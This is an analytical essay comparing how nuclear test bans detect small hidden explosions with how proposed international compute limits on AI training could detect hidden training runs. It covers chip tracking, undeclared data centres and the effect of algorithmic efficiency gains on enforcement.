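Computers have made small tests less valuable in some ways and more valuable in others. Scientists designed much of the present American arsenal on machines that did about ten million operations a second. By 2000, the Academy noted, an ordinary personal computer could do a billion. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted in a letter to Warner that simulation had greatly reduced the need for tests. He still opposed the treaty, partly because the technology was available to everyone and probably helped new nuclear states more than the United States.

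For an established nuclear power, simulation mostly reduces the value of cheating. Leaders of the American laboratories told the 2012 committee that even if they were allowed to conduct hydronuclear tests, they would prefer to spend the money on modelling and laboratory experiments. The United States conducted 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. These experiments use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the treaty allows them. France used its last series of tests, in 1995, to validate a deliberately robust warhead design that it could later put into service without further testing.

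But a simulation's accuracy depends on the data behind it, and a small explosion can provide data that no laboratory experiment can. The National Research Council listed partial validation of design software as one benefit an experienced country might get from hidden tests. A country with only a few past tests would learn more from each new one than a country with hundreds, which already has plenty of data for checking its software. The less experienced country would still lack data on boosting and hydrogen bombs unless it tested at yields that monitors would probably detect.

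## What has happened when a small hidden test was suspected?

There is a partial record of how governments have dealt with small or doubtful explosions. The oldest evidence comes from Soviet underground tests before 1990, which show how often seismologists abroad missed a small explosion. Those tests were lawful, so they provide no evidence about cheating.

### The tests missing from the catalogues

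In 1996 the Russian government published a list of Soviet nuclear tests that included 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards compared it with the open scientific literature, which had a reliable time, place and magnitude for only 271 of them. They looked for the other 69 in the records of Soviet stations 500 to 1,500 kilometres from the site. Eight of the 69 already had a known location and lacked only a magnitude. They found another 31 in the station records. Fifteen had yields below one ton, and 13 took place at the same time as another test that seismologists had detected. They found no signal from the remaining two, both of which had yields above one ton.

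The open literature missed one test in five, but it did not contain everything that American intelligence knew, and the secret American network may have detected some of the missing tests. Missing them probably did not hurt the United States. Soviet designers were lawfully testing at the same site with yields of tens of kilotons and more, so the smallest explosions added little to what they could learn. Under a total ban, the same small tests would have mattered more because they would have been the only source of new data from nuclear explosions, but a country that cheated could not have used a larger lawful test to hide one.

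The National Research Council reported that stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 Soviet explosion at Azgir. But Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that a cavity there hid a Soviet explosion from stations outside the country. Decoupling is therefore a weaker example of a missed test than that paper implies.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

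On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American intelligence had noticed activity at the Russian test site at about the same time, and early analysis put the event close to the site. By the end of the month, newspapers reported that the US government suspected a nuclear test. Russia said it was an earthquake.

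A magnitude of 3.5 corresponds to an explosion of about 110 tons packed tightly in hard rock, according to the National Research Council's formula. But more accurate location estimates placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. The relative strength of its compressional and shear waves resembled that of an earthquake, and a smaller tremor followed a few hours later from about the same place, as an aftershock would. In November, after consulting outside experts, the CIA accepted that the event was not nuclear.

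The suspicion lasted about eleven weeks and had no military effect, because there had been no test. But it became public less than a month before Clinton sent the test-ban treaty to the Senate. The mistake came partly from combining two unrelated pieces of evidence, preparations at a test site and a nearby tremor. The preparations were a good reason to look closely at the tremor, but they couldn't show where it had happened.

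### Russia and the meaning of zero

The later American charges against Russia did not depend on a public seismic signal. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests in breach of its moratorium (Rodgers and Bermudez, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). Russia denied it. The State Department later accused Russia of supercritical experiments, in which a chain reaction briefly sustains itself. Such experiments, sometimes called hydronuclear tests, would violate a zero-yield ban, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

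Part of the difficulty is legal. In June 2019 the CTBTO (2019) published a statement in which a group of senior advisers insisted that all signatories understood the treaty to ban every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so governments may agree that the limit is zero and still disagree about which experiments exceed it.

Washington gave the public little information for judging the charge, as FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained in 2020. The Biden administration's first compliance report still found that Russia was not fully complying with its commitments, according to Bugos and Masterson (2021) in *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The charge survived a change of administration, which makes a purely partisan explanation less likely but doesn't show that the intelligence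 was right.

For six years the accusation had almost no effect on American testing policy. The first Trump and Biden administrations both reaffirmed the American moratorium, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. Nobody has publicly identified a Russian weapon that depended on these experiments. That fits the National Research Council's finding that it could not identify a significant advantage from tests below one ton.

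### The accusation against China

The United States had also been raising doubts about China since 2019, when its compliance report said China had probably carried out several "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018. The report did not accuse China of violating the treaty. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) records that China reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty in April 2020, after the next report appeared. Washington now alleges that China conducted a test two months after that reaffirmation.

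On 6 February 2026, the day after the New START treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to conceal them, according to the text circulated by the American delegation (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but gave no yield for it. He also said that China had been preparing for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the nuclear test ban treaty.

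The same day, the head of the test-ban organisation said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the alleged date, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On 11 February a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

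On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not estimate its size or discuss whether the United States had other intelligence.

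In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. This was more cautious than his first statement. The two are compatible if the first meant that nothing in the data looked like a test, and the second meant that the stations had detected something too faint to identify.

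### One faint signal

Independent seismologists found some support for Yeaw's claim, but not enough to justify his confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, identified the signal independently. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which is typical of explosions. But an earthquake recorded by only one good station can show the same pattern, and NORSAR could not locate the event precisely. It said it could neither confirm nor refute that a test had taken place.

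In February 2022, a larger tremor, of magnitude 4.8, occurred in the same region, close to Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves at stations across central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and nuclear tests, and found that it more closely resembled the earthquakes. Its waves were more than 100 times as large as those of the 2020 event, so there was far more data to compare.

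Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again, looking for weak signals that resembled those of known events in the region. The routine bulletin listed one event for those three days. Kitov's method produced 30, including 12 on 22 June, though analysts had not yet checked them. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry, and he did not single out any as a nuclear test. At that rate, there would be several thousand such events a year. A magnitude of 2.75 is therefore unremarkable in itself, and the case for a test has to rest on the event's location, the shape of its waves and any other American intelligence.

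The one event in the routine bulletin was a separate event of about magnitude 3.9, which came 80 minutes after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez, who found the same event in American records, put it about 200 kilometres from the test site. They also compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. That is weak evidence against a test, since the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave no visible trace.

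SWP draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence, suggesting that the first signal came from a nuclear explosion in a cavity and the second from the cavity's collapse. This would fit Yeaw's description of a single explosion, although SWP also refers to "two clearly distinguishable explosions". However, the collapse should have occurred in the same place as the explosion, and the coordinates that Floyd gave for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. The coordinates may be inaccurate. For a station 720 kilometres away, an error of five degrees in the direction of the waves would move the estimated location by about 60 kilometres. But if the locations are that uncertain, they are also weak evidence that either event took place at the test site.

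SWP also argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because lawful experiments release much less energy. That reasoning is circular, since the yield estimate comes from assuming that the explosion was decoupled.

DiNanno said that Chinese officials had hidden the tests because they knew they were breaking their commitments. A seismogram cannot show officials' motives, so he was either guessing or relying on other sources. If he had other sources, the secret evidence may be much stronger than the public evidence. But other governments had to decide whether to believe him, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that none had confirmed the charge by mid-February.

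### From ten tons to a kiloton

Suppose that it was a nuclear test. Its military importance depends on its yield, which nobody outside government can determine from the signal. SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tons for an explosion packed tightly in rock. The National Research Council's formula for hard, stable rock gives log *Y* = 2.75 − 4.45 = −1.7, or about 20 tons. If the device was in a cavity, the yield could have been much higher:

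| Position of the device | Reduction in signal | Yield, starting from 10 tons | Yield, starting from 20 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 10 tons | 20 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 times | 50–100 tons | 100–200 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 200–400 tons | 400–800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 700 tons | 1,400 tons |

The figures for a tunnel-shaped cavity come from chemical explosions that Kitov cites. The salt figure is the least likely to apply. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier underground tests there were in granite or other rock.

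The committees judged that a test of 10 or 20 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Several hundred tons could be enough to prove a compact battlefield warhead. Yeaw said the purpose was to improve China's ability to fight a nuclear war, according to The Washington Times (2026), and argued that countries do not take such risks without expecting a significant gain. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because a Chinese planner who trusted the cavity to hide the explosion would have seen little risk and might have gone ahead for a modest gain.

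Rodgers and Bermudez also list less threatening explanations. China may have been checking that a warhead would not explode in an accident, or learning how to recognise other countries' decoupled tests. A safety experiment may have released more energy than its designers intended, as an American one did in 1957 when it yielded 500 tons.

China has more to learn from each new explosion because its test record is short, especially since about half of its tests were in the atmosphere and, according to SWP, its instruments were comparatively poor. But nobody has publicly tied a deployed Chinese weapon to the alleged test. The largest known change in China's forces since 2019 is the growth from perhaps 200 or 300 warheads to about 600, which did not require tests. DiNanno devoted much more of his speech to this growth than to testing.

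The United States made the charge more than five and a half years after the event, and this delay is also evidence against a large effect. If the test had given China a militarily significant advantage, American verification would have failed the standard of detecting a violation in time to respond. American analysts may have known earlier and kept quiet, or may have become confident only after later research. In either case, officials have not described any harm from the delay.

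### Testing "on an equal basis"

The political effect has been larger. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon played the announcement down. In February DiNanno said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests, and then made his accusation about Lop Nur. Later that month Yeaw said the United States would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage" but left the decision and timing to Trump, ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* reports.

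It is less clear what the disadvantage is. The United States has far more test data than China and a more advanced programme for studying warheads without explosions. If the complaint is that one side keeps a promise and the other does not, a ten-ton test is as unfair as a ten-kiloton one. American law works similarly. SWP notes that the moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests. A violation can therefore have large political consequences even if it does not change the balance of forces.

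Resuming tests might not work as a punishment, though. Specialists agreed in November 2025 that other countries would follow an American return to full testing and use it to catch up, according to Losey (2025), in *Experts*. DiNanno quoted Iklé's argument that the consequences of a violation determine whether the violator gains. If the American response freed China to test as much as it liked, China could end up better off for having been caught. *L* in the earlier formula would then be negative, and even certain detection would not deter. China might still lose if India also resumed testing, or if more of China's neighbours decided to build nuclear weapons, so the sign of *L* is debatable.

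A quick American test would also produce little useful data, so it would serve mostly as a political signal. SWP gives a lead time of six to ten months for a simple explosion with few instruments, and two to three years for a fully instrumented one. Tests to develop a new weapon could take up to five years to prepare.

By the autumn of 2026 the administration was pursuing other responses. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks with Beijing about China's arsenal and compliance with the test ban. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) explains that the experiment imitated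 a decoupled explosion, the kind Washington attributes to China.

A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the administration was pressing China to agree to such visits. China and Russia had both declined an invitation from the Biden administration to visit Nevada. Visits could reveal more about what happens at Lop Nur than an American test could, particularly if the visitors could leave instruments there. Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended visits in February. They also recommended a fallback close to the Joint Chiefs' thinking in 1963. If Washington insists on testing, it could seek an agreement that permits and monitors very small tests, perhaps up to 500 tons. This would end disputes over tiny violations, but it would also legalise tests large enough to help Chinese designers.

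In November 2026, when the United States had still not resumed explosive testing, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, urged it to do so. According to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026), he wanted to learn how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack. That question would remain even if China had never tested in secret. Underground explosions could answer only part of it, because they imperfectly reproduce the effects of an explosion in the air, where the 1963 treaty still forbids the United States to test.

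## Which AI training runs could a compute agreement fail to see?

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the training of powerful AI systems. These would raise the same problem that Kennedy's advisers faced with a test ban, because a state could break the agreement in secret and small violations would be the hardest to notice. Test-ban negotiators set their limits in kilotons or seismic magnitude, while the AI proposals mostly limit the amount of computation used to train a model.

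### Why count arithmetic?

An AI model consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers do the arithmetic on AI chips, processors designed for this work, which they keep in data centres that provide power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

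The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. At a realistic pace it performs about 10^15 operations a second, so

training compute ≈ number of chips × 10^15 × seconds of training.

Sixteen H100s running for a week perform about 10^22 operations. A leading model takes thousands of chips and several months.

The most developed proposal is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) limit training compute as a stand-in for what models can do. They would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is also easier to monitor, since a large run needs thousands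 of expensive chips that very few factories can make.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. Their draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
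| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 | Free |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Banned |
| Owning a group of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

In the middle band, developers would have to submit their code and data for review before starting a training run. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the main limit.

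The limit of 10^24 operations is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24. The 16-chip rule is meant to support the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and the chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for a compute limit. They write that it hindered the development of larger warheads, and they expect a compute limit to hinder the development of larger and more capable models. They also expect it to make developers less likely to cross a dangerous level of capability by accident, a benefit for which they see no nuclear parallel. They add that numerical limits avoid disputes over the meaning of words, but the 1974 treaty is a poor example of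 this because Soviet compliance with it was long disputed.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that explosions near 150 kilotons were easy to detect, while a secret training run just above 10^24 FLOP might go unnoticed outside the building. In this respect the draft agreement is closer to the 1996 test ban, which forbids even explosions too small for its monitoring network to detect.

### What inspectors could check at a declared site

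*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared training happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large groups of chips exist elsewhere. A cheat will look for the task that the verifier does worst, so good checks on declared sites are of limited use if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

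For declared sites, the basic method resembles an audit. Inspectors work out how many chip-hours went to declared jobs and check that the remainder is too small for a banned run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but a run of 10^24 operations takes only about 280,000, or 0.4 per cent of that total. If the operator spread the run over a year, it would take up 0.03 per cent of the year's total.

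Inspectors could check the declared jobs by repeating parts of them on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also meter the chips' power use or record the data that passes between them. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise when the methods rely on sampling and approximation. They therefore confine their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. By the formula above, 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit. A run near 10^24 operations inside a huge declared data centre would be hard to pick out, much as a small nuclear test is hard to pick out among earthquakes.

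Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in a cruder method, which is to limit communication between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished one. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still run finished models but could not efficiently train a large one together. The method would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code, but it would be less effective against training methods that require less communication.

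Secrecy is an obstacle, as it was in 1963. A finished model is valuable and easy to copy, so neither companies nor governments want foreign inspectors near one. Baker and colleagues suggest jointly secured computers that would examine the sensitive data and report little more than whether a country had complied. These are somewhat like the "black boxes" of the test-ban talks, and there is the same worry that someone has tampered with them. With AI chips, the manufacturers could do so as well as the host country.

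Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once if governments let them in, and that a register of chips would take less than a year. They expected these waits for the more technical methods:

- under two years for a system that recognises training from a chip's power use and communications
- one to three years for sealed monitoring devices that inspectors could add to existing chips
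- two to five years for new chips with stronger built-in security, including the time to replace old ones

A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the built-in controls and still expected them to take two to five years. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could start with little preparation. How well these would work depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal they are.

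### Sites that nobody declares

The draft's appendix calculates how long different-sized groups of chips would take to reach the draft's limits, assuming the chips work together at the pace given earlier.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 10^22 | Time to reach 10^24 | Prospects of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably good |
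| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Poor |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues, who thought intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart had been more cautious, saying that a search for secret data centres might work above 50,000 chips but that a state could probably hide a 5,000-chip site, which draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

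Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, agree with the figure of 10,000 chips for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state actively concealed a site, they would not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their figure for unconcealed sites depends heavily on one open analysis, in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

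On these estimates, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find would exceed the draft's main limit in little more than a day. A site one-tenth the size, which satellites might well miss, could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in five weeks.

Much of the difficulty of detecting violations depends on the limit chosen. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 10,000-chip site would need more than three years to exceed the 10^27 limit, and a 1,000-chip site would need more than thirty. Almost any single site that could exceed it in a reasonable time would be visible from space. As with the American threshold proposal of 1960, a higher limit is easier to enforce but permits more of what the agreement is supposed to prevent.

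Because small sites are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a thousand secret sites of 1,000 chips each. To rule out one such site from records alone, investigators would have to leave fewer than 1,000 chips unaccounted for, or about one in 20,000.

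The draft's timetable also leaves a gap at the start. It gives governments 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips, but the estimate in its appendix for the smallest groups is two years. The appendix also allows until day 100 to register sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, and a site just under that size could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations before then.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, which is called distributed training. Google has trained some of its Gemini models across more than one data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and think a state determined to cheat would accept a 30 per cent increase in cost. The draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single group wherever they are, so such a run is illegal, but its individual sites are no easier to detect.

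More sites also mean more staff, more chips to obtain and more chances of a mistake. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one would be 64 per cent. As with a series of nuclear tests, that chance could be lower if all the sites relied on the same method of concealment.

### How well does the seismic comparison fit?

| Part of the system | Test ban | Compute limit | Match |
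|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Seismic waves | Heat, power use, cooling equipment | Poor |
| Background | Earthquakes, quarry blasts | Other data centres, factories, hospitals | Good |
| Threshold | Yield of one explosion | Number of chips and length of run | Partial |
| Measurement at declared sites | Cable buried near the device | Power meters, records of data traffic, repeated calculations | Good |
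| Inspection | Search of a wide area | Visit to a particular building | Partial |
| Control of supply | None | Tracking of chips from the factory | None |

The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on the signal a violation gives off. An explosion sends out a wave at the moment of the violation, which the tester can weaken but not prevent. A training run produces no such wave. A satellite may show a building with unusually large cooling equipment, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a banned model or running a lawful one. In test-ban terms, outsiders can sometimes detect a data centre but can rarely identify a training run. The 16-chip rule partly solves this, because a large undeclared group of chips is already a violation whatever it has been computing.

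The backgrounds that analysts must search are much more alike, because small data centres outnumber large ones just as small earthquakes do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Below 1 megawatt, ordinary commercial buildings add millions more possible sites. But analysts can return to a building repeatedly and gradually shorten their list, whereas a tremor gives them only one set of records.

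Compute thresholds work differently from yield thresholds because compute adds up over time. Ten 100-ton explosions do not amount to a 1-kiloton test, but a small site can perform as many operations in ten weeks as a site ten times larger can in one week. So no single site size separates the training runs that monitors can see from those they can't. A cheater can use fewer chips for longer, though a longer project also gives informers and intelligence agencies more time to discover it.

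The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, at 24 hours' notice. Twenty is the top of the range the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1963, but it is far too few for random searches. If a country had 1,000 suspicious buildings, 20 random visits would have a 2 per cent chance of finding any particular secret site, so inspectors would need good information about where to go. At the right building, their task would be much easier than that of nuclear inspectors, who might have had to search 300 square kilometres and then drill. Scher and colleagues note that anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is.

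The voting rule is a more serious problem. An inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto a visit to its own territory. Under the 1996 test ban, no single country can block an inspection. A veto would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but the other side still wouldn't learn what was in the building.

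### Since "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. They conceded that "today, the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

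The first responses were mostly domestic or voluntary. The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for American regulation. It defined pacing as control over when developers build AI above a given level of capability, which compute limits can only approximate. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework that third parties could verify. Outside auditors could check the companies that joined, but the framework would not help them find a secret government project.

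Technical work has also continued, mostly on chips whose location is already known. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world, but does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends verification to the research itself. Koopmanschap and Barten found the same imbalance in the eight proposals they compared, which focused more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute.

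## Would unseen small training runs matter more than unseen small tests?

Supporters of a test ban argued that any explosion small enough to escape notice would be too small to affect the strategic balance. A similar argument applies to a limit on training compute. AI models have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them, so a run small enough to hide should produce a model much less capable than the best ones. An agreement that stopped the large runs would then remove most of the danger, even if it missed some small ones.

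In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) makes a modest version of this argument after reviewing how inspectors check nuclear agreements. Baker thinks even a narrow treaty might reduce some of the serious dangers, because AI development increasingly relies on large numbers of specialised chips, but does not estimate how much risk would remain. In a footnote, Baker adds that a compute limit should ideally change over time, in case better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous development.

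Two years later, Baker and colleagues also left smaller-scale activities out of their verification scheme. They warned that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had used fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to determine whether that limit addressed the underlying concern.

### How far behind is a small run?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate the gap. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. They relate capability to compute with the formula

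*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. The average was 0.168.

If two developers use the same methods and one has a hundredth of the other's compute, the smaller developer's model will be weaker by 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 units. That is nearly three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. If the gap stayed that wide, the case for tolerating small hidden runs would be fairly strong.

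### What the cheat has at the end

A nuclear test gives weapon designers data, but a deployed weapon is still years away, whereas a training run produces a working model. The model is a computer file that its owner can copy quickly and run on any suitable chips.

Baker's account of nuclear inspections suggests that a training run is more like acquiring uranium or plutonium than like testing a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, concentrates on tracking these materials. Getting enough of either is the hardest step towards a bomb, and designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Similarly, once a training run is finished, the hardest part is over.

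A cheat also has to escape detection fewer times in AI training than in nuclear testing. One successful training run can be enough, whereas monitors have six chances to notice a new warhead if it takes half a dozen tests. Developers do many smaller experiments before the main run, but some of these would fall below 10^22 operations, where the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval or monitoring.

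The National Academy of Sciences was also willing to tolerate small tests because the countries best able to hide them had the least to gain. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to AI, because a country with strong laboratories and many chips is better able both to hide a training run and to use what it produces.

### The same compute buys more each year

A kiloton in 2026 is the same as a kiloton in 1963, but a training run of 10^24 operations produces a better model every year because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. This is called algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that developers needed 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 to reach the same result in image recognition, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

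Ho and colleagues found a much faster rate for recent models. They held *k* fixed and found that *b* rose by 0.297 units a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This estimate is very uncertain. It depends heavily on *k*. The three Llama generations gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, with a full range from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The table shows what different rates would mean for a run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's main limit.

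| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent with today's methods after 2 years | After 3 years | Time to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–19) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 9 years |
| 2 times | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |

The last column uses 10^26 because of a disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In December 2026 its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. On the central estimate, a run at the draft treaty's limit could match many of the leading models of 2026 by the middle of 2029.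 If one of those models took only 3 × 10^25 operations, a run at the limit would match it in under two years.

A cheat would have no reason to stop at 10^24 operations, though. The size of the run would depend on how many chips the cheat could hide and for how long. The next table shows how long hidden sites would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations with today's methods, if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

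| Start of training | Operations needed | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| In 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 months | 5 years |
| In 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 month | 11 months |
| In 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5 days | 8 weeks |

Satellites might well miss the 1,000-chip site and would probably miss the smaller one. Nuclear tests became easier to detect over time, as better instruments lowered the smallest detectable yield by a factor of about four between 1963 and 2012. Algorithmic progress would make hidden training runs harder to detect, since at a sixfold yearly gain it reduces the compute a cheat needs by the same factor in about nine months.

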